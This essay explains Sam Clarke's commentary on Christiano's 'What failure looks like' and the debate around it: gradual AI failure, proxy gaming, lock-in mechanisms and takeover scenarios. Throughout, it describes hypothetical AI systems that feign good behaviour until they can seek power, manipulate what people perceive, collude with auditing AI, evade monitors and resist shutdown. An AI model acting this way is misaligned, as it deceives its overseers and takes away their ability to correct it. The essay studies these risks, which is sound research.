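# Sam Clarke's "Clarifying 'What failure looks like'": Gradual AI Failure and Whether It Can Be Reversed

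## What did Christiano describe, and what did Clarke set out to clarify?

Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* is an essay about how advanced AI could go wrong slowly, and whether people could still reverse the damage once they noticed it. Clarke published it on 20 September 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The essay comments on *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019 by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Christiano told two stories, here called Part 1 and Part 2, in which AI improves without a sudden leap and spreads widely through the economy before things go badly. He rejected the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

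Both stories assume that researchers have failed to solve what Christiano calls intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) had defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns motive rather than competence, so an assistant who buys apples in the belief that the operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano admitted that “trying” is an imprecise word to use of a machine, and warned against inferring a system's motive from the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution, for example, optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but humans mostly care about other things. In Part 1, the systems pursue roughly the targets people gave them, but the targets are poor ones, while in Part 2 some systems pursue something else.

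### Part 1: getting what can be measured

Christiano's first example is an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search it for whatever will move him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice has no such score to go by. That person has to understand why a piece of advice would lead to a good result, and trial and error cannot supply the understanding. The essay has five more pairs of this kind:

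| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure, as when an item in the left column stands in for its neighbor on the right. Institutions relied on proxies long before machine learning. Christiano claims that machine learning widens the gap between proxies and goals, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for whatever raises the proxy. Tobias Baumann asked in a comment on the essay why AI should make an old human failing worse. Christiano replied that in practice "machine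 learning" mostly means a few technologies that try many things and repeat what works, or that pick the option they predict will work. He agreed that AI in general need not be like this. Part 1 is therefore a forecast about these methods, and it would be much weaker if developers learned to train systems on goals that nobody can score.

For a while the proxies serve people well. Companies profit by delivering value to customers, and the police reduce complaints by making the streets safer. Then the proxies stop matching what people want. The easiest way to increase profit becomes manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the easiest way to reduce complaints becomes suppressing them and hiding police failures. Legislators' systems learn to produce convincing stories about problems solved. Investors still own their shares, but the advisers around them persuade them that their money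 is changing the world when it is not.

In Christiano's account, people notice the problems at first, and they respond by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses case by case. This works as long as they can follow what the systems are doing. As the arrangement grows more complicated, finding fixes becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then use trial and error for this too, which requires another measurable target, so they end up relying on one proxy to keep the others in check. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals collectively work against any large attempt at repair.

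Christiano did not expect a moment when everyone would agree that something had gone wrong. In his scenario, much of the public vaguely senses a problem and backs misdirected reforms. A state that sharply slows AI falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated people sincerely disagree, since people really are getting richer and the forces taking control away from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. He called this "going out with a whimper". In a podcast interview two years later (Filan, 2021), he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never quite get carried out. This person has the money on paper but cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

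In the comments, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the story was a forecast or a description of a decline already under way. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, somewhat expected the problem to solve itself. In the story, human reasoning stays the same while machines improve, but Shah thought people would use capable AI to strengthen their own reasoning. If AI helps people see what a proxy leaves out about as fast as it helps others exploit the omission, the patching period could continue indefinitely.

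### Part 2: systems that seek influence

The second story begins in training, which tries out a vast number of policies, meaning ways of turning inputs into actions, and keeps those that score well. Suppose one of these policies seeks influence, by which Christiano meant control over things that matter, including armies. He later regretted the word because readers took it to mean persuasion. If the policy understands its situation, it will do its assigned task well, because people deploy and trust systems that perform well. In an example Christiano gave later, a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run can work out that the way to get them is to score well in training now, so it does, and training selects it. The score alone doesn't show whether a system cares about the task or performs it as a means to something else.

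Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he gave reasons on each side. Influence is useful for a great many goals, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target, so a broad search seems more likely to find one of the many goals that make influence useful. On the other hand, training changes policies in small steps, so it might settle on roughly the right behavior before any policy is clever enough to fake it. But later systems would be clever enough, and if their grasp of the intended goal was still imperfect, a little more influence-seeking would raise their score as much as a little more understanding. He judged it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

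Influence-seeking behavior would be hard to remove once present. If people give more power to systems that seem well behaved, then the best way for a system to gain power is to seem well behaved. Monitoring helps only while the monitor understands more than the system it watches. If the monitor has to be another AI system, it is susceptible to the same pressure.

Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful at first, and the collapse comes later. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when an automated company runs off with money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being switched off. People deal with these small failures, perhaps so well that they never get a medium-sized warning. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could no longer recover if many systems failed together. A system that cooperated because people could punish or replace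 it may then have less reason to do so, because it may expect to hold more power after a breakdown than before one.

A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures push conditions further from those the other systems were trained for, so those systems begin to fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. Unlike an ordinary disaster, it leaves behind capable influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot get rid of. He also allowed for a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that it is ignored.

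Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, objected that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He noted that world leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but nobody worries about this. Wei Dai answered that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo later became less confident in the scenario because the essay never specifies what the failing systems do or what makes some shocks recoverable and others not. This criticism is fair, since *What failure looks like* is a sketch, and Part 2 gives the least detail about the catastrophe itself.

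The two parts can overlap. An influence-seeking system may abruptly end a Part 1 world, and Christiano saw no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. Both stories need AI to be in wide use before the crisis, which becomes less likely the faster progress goes. He wrote that with fast enough progress, the basic problems would be much the same but would play out within a single AI laboratory instead of across the world. In the comments, he said his median outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

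### Clarke's two questions

Clarke's post covers only Part 1, which Clarke found “more confusing and nebulous” than Part 2. It took about 70 hours of work, mostly during a summer research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and conversations with about ten people. Clarke labeled the result a best guess. It opens by reducing Part 1 to five steps:

1. Easy-to-measure goals are already easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones.
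2. Machine learning is especially good at the easy-to-measure kind, as long as nobody has a satisfactory technical solution to intent alignment.
3. People try to harness this by designing proxies for what they care about and deploying AI systems across society to optimize them, in law enforcement, legislation and the market.
4. They give these systems more and more influence, until the systems that run law enforcement, say, may be making all the decisions.
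5. The proxies eventually come apart from the real goals, but by then people cannot take the influence back, and humanity has permanently lost some of its ability to steer.

Clarke's summary is broadly faithful to the original but differs from it in two places. It omits the period in which people see the proxies failing and successfully repair them. Clarke also writes that people lose some of their ability to influence society's course, whereas Christiano wrote that they lose "any real ability" to do so. The second change makes the outcome milder, although Christiano's closing line, in which human values survive as one force among many, partly supports it.

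Clarke then identified two gaps, both of which arise because nobody has to die in Part 1. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some comparably drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential, so a scenario without extinction can qualify only if the harm lasts. Clarke uses "lock-in" to mean that people get stuck on a worse path and cannot leave it, even if they come to see that it is worse. The first gap is how likely lock-in is, since Christiano asserts that it happens without quite showing why. The second is how bad the locked-in world would be.

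In a comment on Christiano's original essay, Carl Shulman argued that in-between outcomes are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as manipulation by social media feeds. If people had lost the power to undo such damage, they would go on to lose nearly everything. On that view, societies would pass quickly through the half-steered world of Part 1, toward either recovery or near-total loss. In effect, Clarke tries to explain what could prevent the recovery. Most of the post covers five mechanisms that could make the situation permanent, ranging from commercial competition to resistance by the AI systems themselves. Clarke offers only rough thoughts on severity at the end, and partly revised this reading of Part 1 in 2021.

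Clarke set aside a third possibility in a footnote, which was that Part 1 might make other disasters more likely or worse without being an existential catastrophe itself. A health-advice system built to minimize short-term deaths in a pandemic might recommend a total lockdown. That could cause more deaths later by damaging mental health and the economy, harms that are slower to appear and harder to count.

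### How seriously did researchers take it?

In August 2020, a month before the post appeared, Clarke and two colleagues surveyed people who worked on AI safety and governance. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported 75 responses from 135 people invited. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The mean probability was 18% for Part 1, 16% for Part 2, and 16% for the classic scenario in which a single hostile system rapidly becomes capable of dominating the world. The other two scenarios were war and deliberate misuse.

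Part 1's small lead means little. The medians for the five named scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had the highest median, at 20%. Respondents also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Respondents had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

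In the survey, Clarke and colleagues described Part 1 as a permanent loss of "some influence over the future" and told respondents to leave out cases in which Part 2 or the single fast takeover also occurred. The 18% therefore covers Part 1 on its own, in a fairly mild form, among people who had already been told to assume a catastrophe. Clarke and colleagues said they would do many things differently in a second survey and advised readers to take the findings cautiously.

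The same respondents gave a median probability of about 10% for a catastrophe, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which drew on the unpublished full paper. Multiplying that median by the mean figure for Part 1 gives Part 1 a probability of roughly 2%, but combining a median with a mean makes this an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Astral Codex Ten also noted a slight tendency for respondents to worry most about the dangers closest to their own work, with policy people leaning towards war and misuse and technical people towards failures of optimization.

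The survey does support the claim that by 2020 the field had spread its attention beyond the single fast takeover. Of the respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for that scenario since entering the field, yet it had received far more scrutiny than the alternatives they now considered about as likely. Experts still did not agree, and a 2025 survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, took a “massive divergence” in their views on AI risk as its starting point.

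## Why might people be unable to change course?

In *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (December 2019), the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky objected to Part 1 on the grounds that people usually notice when a crude target produces absurd results, and then stop using it. The post, published nine months before Clarke's, begins with George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best choice under a set of constraints. Dantzig once used it to plan his own meals, and the program prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar.

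Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Dantzig's account of trying to lose weight on his doctor's orders in the early 1950s. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and used an IBM 701 computer to search more than 500 foods for the diet that would make him feel fullest. As a proxy for fullness, he used the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so each extra gallon raised the score. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water, spat them out, and capped the cubes at three. The program then suggested two pounds of bran, and after he capped the bran, two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne took over, borrowed the good ideas from the menus, and put him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds.

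Grue_Slinky concluded that people apply a new method as widely as they can, learn where it fails, and rarely do much harm in the process. Computers had not made anyone forget about love or justice, so people who believed Part 1 had to explain why machine learning would be different. One commenter answered that Dantzig's program only gave advice he could ignore. A system that acts on its own can do damage before anyone reviews its decisions, and its mistakes are subtler.

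That reply explains why people might notice the problem late, but not why they would then fail to fix it. Clarke's five mechanisms are, in effect, ways of losing the other advantages that Dantzig's household had. The bouillon was disgusting at the first sip. No rival family was getting ahead by drinking it, and nobody in the house made money from it. Anne still knew how to cook, and the computer did nothing to keep its menus in use.

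Grue_Slinky's second objection was that companies already used a lot of machine learning by 2019, so signs of a gradual failure should have appeared, but Grue_Slinky saw none. A commenter replied that AI still had very little economic effect, while Part 1 describes a world in which it runs perhaps 90% of the economy or more. The commenter also saw an early sign in the complaints about biased algorithms, because nobody can measure how fair a classifier is. The reply is reasonable, but if the decisive evidence appears only once AI runs most of the economy, it may come too late to be useful.

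The remaining objection was that machine learning had many weaknesses, and Christiano had not explained why he focused on one of them, the gap between what people mean and what they measure. Machine learning also did badly without huge datasets. A country's GDP, for example, is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from. The commenter expected progress to remove the other weaknesses and thought the one Christiano chose was the most likely to remain. Part 1 therefore depends on a forecast about which problems researchers will solve last.

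### What could delay a correction

Clarke's first mechanism is short-term incentives. Suppose a mayor judges the police chief by the number of reported crimes, and the chief installs an AI system that keeps this number down by directing patrols and deciding how officers record complaints. The chief may realize that some victims have stopped reporting crimes. But switching the system off would make the figures worse, and the mayor might then replace the chief with someone who would switch it back on. Companies and governments face the same pressure when their rivals use AI to win customers or votes. This creates a collective action problem, in which they might all prefer that everyone hold back, but anyone who holds back alone loses influence.

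The city can solve its version of the problem fairly easily, because the mayor can change how the city judges its chief. Nobody has such authority over rival states, so the mechanism is strongest between countries that fear falling behind one another.

Clarke's real-world example was predictive policing in the United States. On Clarke's account, the algorithms are biased against people of color, and departments keep using them because they are cheaper than hiring staff to think about fairness. In a comment, Rohin Shah was not sure that people would, even on reflection, choose higher crime and higher costs with only human bias over lower crime and lower costs with a biased algorithm. Clarke accepted the point, but added that using an algorithm now may entrench it or set a precedent, which would matter more once the systems were more powerful. If, as Shah's doubt suggests, nobody can say whether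 the algorithm is worse than what it replaced, then ambiguity is as much an obstacle to reform as incentives are.

Regulatory capture is the second mechanism. People who benefit from a system will resist attempts to restrain it. In the city, these would include the company that sells the software and a mayor who won re-election on falling crime. They can pay lobbyists to fight an independent audit, while the victims whose complaints went unrecorded don't know about one another. As an example, Clarke says that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, although it knew about the trouble that misinformation and poor data protection had caused in the 2016 election. Companies have long lobbied this way, and legislatures sometimes overcome it, so it can explain years of delay but hardly a permanent loss.

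Clarke's third mechanism is ambiguity about whether anything is wrong. Reported crime in the city has fallen, part of the fall is real, and residents say they feel safer. Critics who suspect a problem have no data to set against the chart that the system's defenders can show. Clarke credits Shahar Avin, from their discussion of the post, with the point that people can argue more easily about things they can measure. Ambiguity also makes collective action harder, since people who disagree about how serious a problem is will not agree on sacrifices to fix it. Clarke thought AI could make this worse by producing misinformation, which could distract the people trying to work out what was going wrong even if it convinced no one.

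Investigators could settle some of these disputes if they could find out how a system reaches its decisions, but Clarke feared that they could not. People who tamper with figures in a human institution risk exposure, as eventually happened with CompStat, a system for tracking police performance, but machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that they are much easier to interpret than human beings, so replacing people with AI systems one at a time would not make institutions harder to understand. A single system that replaced a whole institution might well be harder to understand, but Shah expected that by then it would probably be too late to prevent the failure.

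Another commenter, Ofer, thought this was the wrong comparison. Researchers can read a network's internal numbers more easily than a brain, but it is still easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because one can ask that editor or other editors. Ofer also expected competition to favor replacing whole institutions, and worried that an executive's AI adviser and a regulator's AI adviser might interact in ways nobody could follow. Shah found that unlikely, because developers would probably train such systems to communicate in ordinary language.

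Clarke conceded that Part 1 is closer to AI replacing individual people, but doubted that institutions would stay understandable even then. Human organizations are built for people who start at the bottom, learn, and slowly earn trust. An AI chief executive could copy itself to do the intern's work. A police department run this way might drop the ranks, handovers and paperwork that now let an outsider trace a decision. Shah agreed, and called the case for continued interpretability "not a particularly strong argument". But systems that can answer questions in English weaken Ofer's comparison with the editor, if their answers are true.

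### What could make the loss permanent

Incentives, lobbying and ambiguity could delay a repair for decades without making it impossible. Clarke relies on the other two mechanisms, dependency and opposition, to explain why the loss would be permanent. Shah also thought these two were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

Dependency would build up slowly. After twenty years, the police department may have closed its academy and have no detectives who have ever worked a case without the system, so switching it off would leave the city without a working police force. Clarke compares this to electricity. If a study found that electricity would make the distant future worse, people would look for flaws in the study and ways to modify the grid, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity, because doing so would destabilize society and make conflict more likely. Clarke expects AI to create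 a deeper dependency than earlier technologies did. Farming and industry destroyed many skills but still needed people at most stages of production, whereas the economy in Part 1 mostly runs without them.

However, people can need AI without needing AI that pursues a particular proxy. The people in Clarke's electricity example would try to modify the grid, and the city could replace its police system with a better one without leaving the streets unpoliced. It could also reopen the academy, at some expense. Dependency prevents people from giving up AI altogether, but it traps them only while nobody can build systems that pursue harder-to-measure goals. Carl Shulman expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build such systems. Clarke partly recognizes this limit when introducing the opposition mechanism, granting that the other four mechanisms, including dependency, might only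 delay recovery and make it harder.

The systems' opposition therefore has to be the main reason people can't change course, and Clarke describes two forms of it. In the milder form, the systems raise the indicators so effectively that people see less and less reason to intervene, and eventually they manipulate what people perceive and value. Clarke cites a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms, which maximize clicks, push users towards extreme views because extreme users are more predictable. A commenter under Grue_Slinky's critique quoted someone else's notes of Russell making this argument. The note-taker had added that, according to Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, the company had changed this some time earlier. In the city, residents would stop complaining and sincerely report that they felt safe. Clarke presents this as one way the loss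 could become permanent, but the loss would last only as long as the deception, which a single leaked database might end.

In the stronger form, the systems act to prevent people from switching them off. Turning off the police system would lower residents' reported sense of security, at least for a while, so a system that maximizes this measure would score better by preventing the shutdown. How it could do so depends on how general it is. A narrow system that minimizes each day's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't file any. Clarke imagines a more general system dividing its opponents' attention, cutting funds for research into AI with hard-to-measure goals, and undermining opposition leaders.

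Successful resistance of this kind could be permanent, but it would also make Part 1 very similar to Part 2. A system that disables the institutions able to correct it is an influence-seeking system, whatever goal its developers trained it on. Christiano's wording in *What failure looks like* allows for a less dramatic case, in which millions of systems together block reform though no single one resists very cleverly. Clarke's argument is least secure in claiming that the loss would be permanent, since neither Clarke nor Christiano shows that these small pressures would add up instead of canceling out. The police system scores better when residents report fewer crimes, but an insurance company's system may need accurate reports and might expose the missing ones.

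### Three precedents

Clarke then asks whether these mechanisms have operated before, starting with climate change. A power company that gives up fossil fuels on its own will lose business to its competitors. Clarke reports that five oil companies, including BP and Shell, had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying to weaken EU climate law, and that scientists did not reach a consensus on human responsibility until the 1990s. So incentives, capture and ambiguity delayed action until some of the damage was irreversible. But as Clarke points out, the damage is irreversible because of the physics of the climate, not because of dependency or opposition. People can still cut emissions. The case is good evidence that long delays happen, but few people would dispute that.

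The agricultural revolution is Clarke's example of incentives and dependency. Farming communities grew larger than their hunter-gatherer neighbors and displaced them, so each community had a reason to farm even if farmers led worse lives. Clarke lists epidemics, harder physical labor and a poorer diet among the harms of farming, but notes that the evidence on diet is controversial. After some generations, a farming community could not go back to hunting and gathering, because it had too many people to feed that way and had probably lost some of the skills.

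Farming societies could not return to hunting and gathering, but that is different from being unable to improve the way they lived. Farmers continued to run their own societies, and in the very long run farming supported the science and medicine that made most people better off than any hunter-gatherer.

Shah thought Clarke's third case, the colonization of New Zealand, most closely resembled how this kind of failure might happen. The Māori were the only people in New Zealand in 1769, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of power over its future. Most early contact was peaceful. Each tribe gained by trading land for tools and guns, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went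 to war. Clarke sees incentives, ambiguity and opposition in this case, in that order.

Clarke writes that in 1848 the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. This matches the Canterbury Purchase, also known as Kemp's Deed, in which chiefs of the Ngāi Tahu tribe accepted £2,000. *Land purchased from Ngāi Tahu*, in New Zealand's official encyclopedia Te Ara, puts the area at 20 million acres, or about 30% of the country. The tribe's own account, *Kemp’s Deed, 1848* (2017), gives 13,551,400 acres, which is closer to a fifth. The boundaries were vague, and people have argued about them ever since. The Crown reserved only 6,359 acres for the tribe.

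The purchase looks less like a willing trade than Clarke's summary suggests. According to Jane England's *Land sold for under 0.1 p.c. of asking price*, a 1987 newspaper report on a Waitangi Tribunal hearing, Ngāi Tahu first asked for £5 million. The tribe accepted £2,000 only after the Crown promised that it could keep the land it wanted and its rights to gather food. The Christchurch Art Gallery notes that the treaty gave the Crown the exclusive right to buy Māori land. Crown officials set tight deadlines and threatened to buy Ngāi Tahu territory from other tribes that did not own it. Such a threat works best when tribes cannot act together, so the difficulty of collective action was part of the problem, but the Crown was deliberately exploiting it.

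The case is also a better example of lock-in than Clarke's summary shows. The English text of the deed, reproduced by Public Access New Zealand, makes the land the property of the white people "for ever". Christchurch City Libraries' *Te Kerēme* records that the Crown failed to deliver the schools, hospitals and reserves it had agreed to, and that the chief Matiaha Tiramōrehu made the first formal complaint in 1849. Ngāi Tahu leaders therefore knew by the year after the sale that the Crown was breaking its word, but the Tribunal was still hearing their claim 139 years after the sale.

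The New Zealand analogy is limited because the British were a rival people with their own army and aims. The Māori had not built them, set their goals, or put them in charge of anything. New Zealand is therefore a better precedent for Part 2, in which the systems have goals that nobody gave them. None of the three cases shows people losing control to tools they had designed to pursue a measurable target.

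Clarke considered the precedents modest support, calling them "far from decisive". Clarke chose them to illustrate the mechanisms and left it to later work to look for cases where the mechanisms failed to operate. The ozone layer would be a good first case. Manufacturers of ozone-destroying chemicals profited from them and disputed the science, yet governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals. Without a count of such successes, the precedents show that lock-in can happen but give little idea of how often.

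### Too slow to notice, too fast to fix

The speed of change also affects whether people correct it. Faster change is harder to ignore, and Clarke suspects that people would have acted together on climate change sooner if its effects had come faster. But faster change leaves less time to respond, and AI may speed everything up. Clarke cites Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

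Clarke discusses the speed of change in terms of warning shots, limited accidents that reveal a danger in time to act on it. If change is too slow, these accidents don't happen or people ignore them, and if it is too fast, the first accident is already the catastrophe. Clarke was very uncertain where AI would fall between these extremes, but leaned towards thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

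This argument assumes that warnings work at some speed in between. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that argues for an immediate halt to frontier AI development, gives reasons to doubt this. An effective warning would have to come early enough, happen suddenly, make a strong impression and surprise people. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone would need to have a workable policy ready. The essay argues it is quite plausible that no event will meet all these conditions. It points out that COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

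Part 1 does badly by this standard, because its harms are gradual and people can easily blame them on something else. Suppose a newspaper discovered that the police system had been discarding complaints. The city would probably fire the chief, demand better record-keeping, and perhaps buy a second AI system to audit the first. These steps would repair one proxy but leave in place the arrangement that produced it. People may not even agree that they had a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation. Since nothing terrible has happened yet, a skeptic can always call the same event a minor bug that is easy to patch.

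Clarke advised preparing in advance by setting up institutions likely to respond well and building a reputable literature that describes what early warnings would look like. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar case and says almost nobody is working on it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says the world is not ready to make full use of warning shots. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. For Part 1, such tracking would need measures that the AI systems are not already optimizing. In the city, that could mean asking residents directly whether they had been victims of a crime, and never using the answers to judge the police.

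## What kind of AI does Part 1 assume, and how bad would the outcome be?

Only one of Clarke's five mechanisms, opposition by the AI systems, seemed able to make the loss of control permanent, and the strength of that opposition depends on what the systems can do. In 2020, Clarke left open whether the AI in Part 1 would be general and plan years ahead, or would resemble Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of a future in which many separate programs each do a limited job with limited resources. Clarke thought people's prospects were better in Drexler's world, where no system would plan a long campaign against its critics.

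Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that strong incentives push away from such a world. Anyone seeking economic, political or military gain can benefit in the short run from deploying a system that plans far ahead on open-ended problems, but Kosoy expected such systems to eventually destroy everything people value.

### The reading that Clarke withdrew

In January 2021, Richard Ngo examined the dangers of narrow, non-agentic AI, which handles a limited range of tasks and does not make and carry out its own plans. He took Part 1 to be a danger of this kind and found it implausible, mainly because such an exceptional claim needs exceptional evidence. The public case for it consisted of Clarke's follow-up and half a blog post by Christiano. The claim went against the ordinary expectation that new technology does more good than harm and that people stop using it in plainly disastrous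 ways.

Ngo also objected that the systems in Part 1 do things no narrow system could learn, such as extorting money and concealing the failures of the police. Developers can hardly train a system on whether a particular kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later, and a system that hid crimes would also have to keep independent surveys from revealing them. These tasks take reasoning about as general as a person's. A system with such abilities should also be able to follow vague instructions, as people do, so it is unclear why it would still pursue a crude target. If it understands the instructions and resists them anyway, Ngo argued, then Part 1 describes the familiar worry about misaligned agents.

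He also doubted that competition would force anyone to hand over so much power. The largest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, and politicians showed little sign of ruthlessly maximizing anything, even GDP.

Christiano answered that he had never meant to describe narrow or non-agentic systems. The AI in Part 1 understands the world well, but its developers work by trial and error because they cannot see how a system reasons and can only keep the systems that get good results.

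Much of the exchange concerned generalization, or how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. Ngo pointed out that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has little in common with reducing it over ten years. He argued that developers would therefore train systems to follow many kinds of instructions on short tasks and rely on this behavior generalizing to long ones, and that a system that follows instructions would have no particular tendency to pursue measurable goals. Christiano thought a system might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly, which would look the same as following instructions until the system could fool that person.

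Ngo's best reply was that people would also judge systems in ways too slow and expensive to use in training. Whole academic fields might study what a deployed system had done, and training would not have given it practice at fooling them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between training and these slower evaluations. He thought developers would look for training methods that also did well on the slow evaluations, and that if a system's skills already extended from one-second tasks to one-month tasks, two-year tasks were not much further. Neither could settle the matter by argument. Ngo ended up more sympathetic to Part 1 and added a note to his criticism saying he no longer fully endorsed it. Christiano often argued that people who really tried would have at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting systems to generalize as intended.

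Clarke had misread Part 1 in the same way, and corrected the mistake in a 2021 comment that begins *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT “narrow” or “non-agentic”*. The systems in both parts are equally general and agentic, and in both they gain control of humanity's future, much as humans gained control of gorillas' future. The difference is that systems in Part 1 learn to produce high scores, while those in Part 2 learn to seek influence and behave well until they no longer have to. Clarke added that human judges would not obviously solve the problem. If the city stopped counting complaints and asked a panel of residents to rate its police system, the system could learn to impress the panel.

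The correction rules out the more comforting version of Part 1 and makes the argument much less novel. Clarke came to think that Part 1 raises essentially the same concern as the older case for AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but in more detail and in a form that also works when progress is slow.

In a later exchange, a commenter argued that none of the five mechanisms could make a misaligned world permanent unless the AI systems sought power. The commenter saw no reason for bad incentives and ambiguity to worsen over the centuries, attributed regulatory capture to the people who own the AI, and said people can improve a system they depend on, as YouTube did when it changed a recommendation algorithm that had maximized clicks. Christiano agreed that power-seeking was the main way the outcome in Part 1 would become permanent. He thought that without it, poor proxies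 would mostly mean a missed opportunity to use AI for problems such as improving government.

The other mechanisms still matter because they use up the time available for correction. Christiano had told Ngo that heavy investment in alignment might begin only five to ten years before economic growth became explosive. A stable society can survive ten years of lobbying and confusion, but if AI is improving that fast, the systems might be strong enough to resist correction by the end of those ten years.

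### Where Part 1 fits among other scenarios

In September 2021, Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover. They defined takeover as a situation where AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. They sorted the stories by whether AI improves suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems are misaligned.

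Outer misalignment means the objective used in training does not capture what people want. A police system is outer misaligned if its developers trained it to reduce reported crime and it learned to do that. Inner misalignment means the trained system pursues a goal different from the training objective. For example, a police system might have learned the goal of avoiding shutdown, and it might reduce reported crime only because that keeps it in service.

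| Scenario | Progress | Systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system quickly becomes superintelligent | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Andrew Critch's "Flash economy" | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| Part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| A later failure story by Christiano | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Critch's "Production Web" | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

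Three of the stories have identical entries. To tell them apart, Clarke and Martin imagined the training objective as a "sensory window", like a huge bank of camera feeds, made up of human feedback and figures such as GDP and unemployment. Training favors systems that make the view look good. If the window is small, a system can easily fake a good view. If it is large and detailed, faking becomes difficult, and for a long time the easiest way to improve the view is to improve the world.

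Part 1 has the largest window of the three, so life continues to look fairly good while people lose control. The window is smaller in Christiano's later story, where a factory's AI colludes with the auditors' AI to report revenue that does not exist. People patch the problem, but eventually the systems seize the sensors and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere. In Production Web, the systems maximize output without regard for human approval and use up the drinking water and the oxygen.

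A better proxy therefore makes the final outcome milder, but it also produces fewer warning shots, because the systems avoid any accident that would show up in the window. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to escape Part 1 by steadily improving the measures. With each improvement, the city's police system would cause fewer scandals, so people would have less reason to ask whether they could still replace it.

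### How bad would it be?

In the 2020 post, Clarke listed four ways the world of Part 1 might turn out:

- Humans become so much weaker than AI that they slowly die out, as insect species do today.
- AI cures disease and aging, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
- Life is better than it is now, but human values are one force among many, and people get to use only 1% of the resources they could have had in the wider universe.
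- Life is much better than it is now, because people corrected the proxies along the way until they captured much of what matters, though humanity still falls short of its full potential.

Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today would welcome either of the last two outcomes. They are catastrophes only compared with the far larger future humanity might have had. Clarke thought Christiano had the 1% world in mind, but did not see why that outcome was the most likely.

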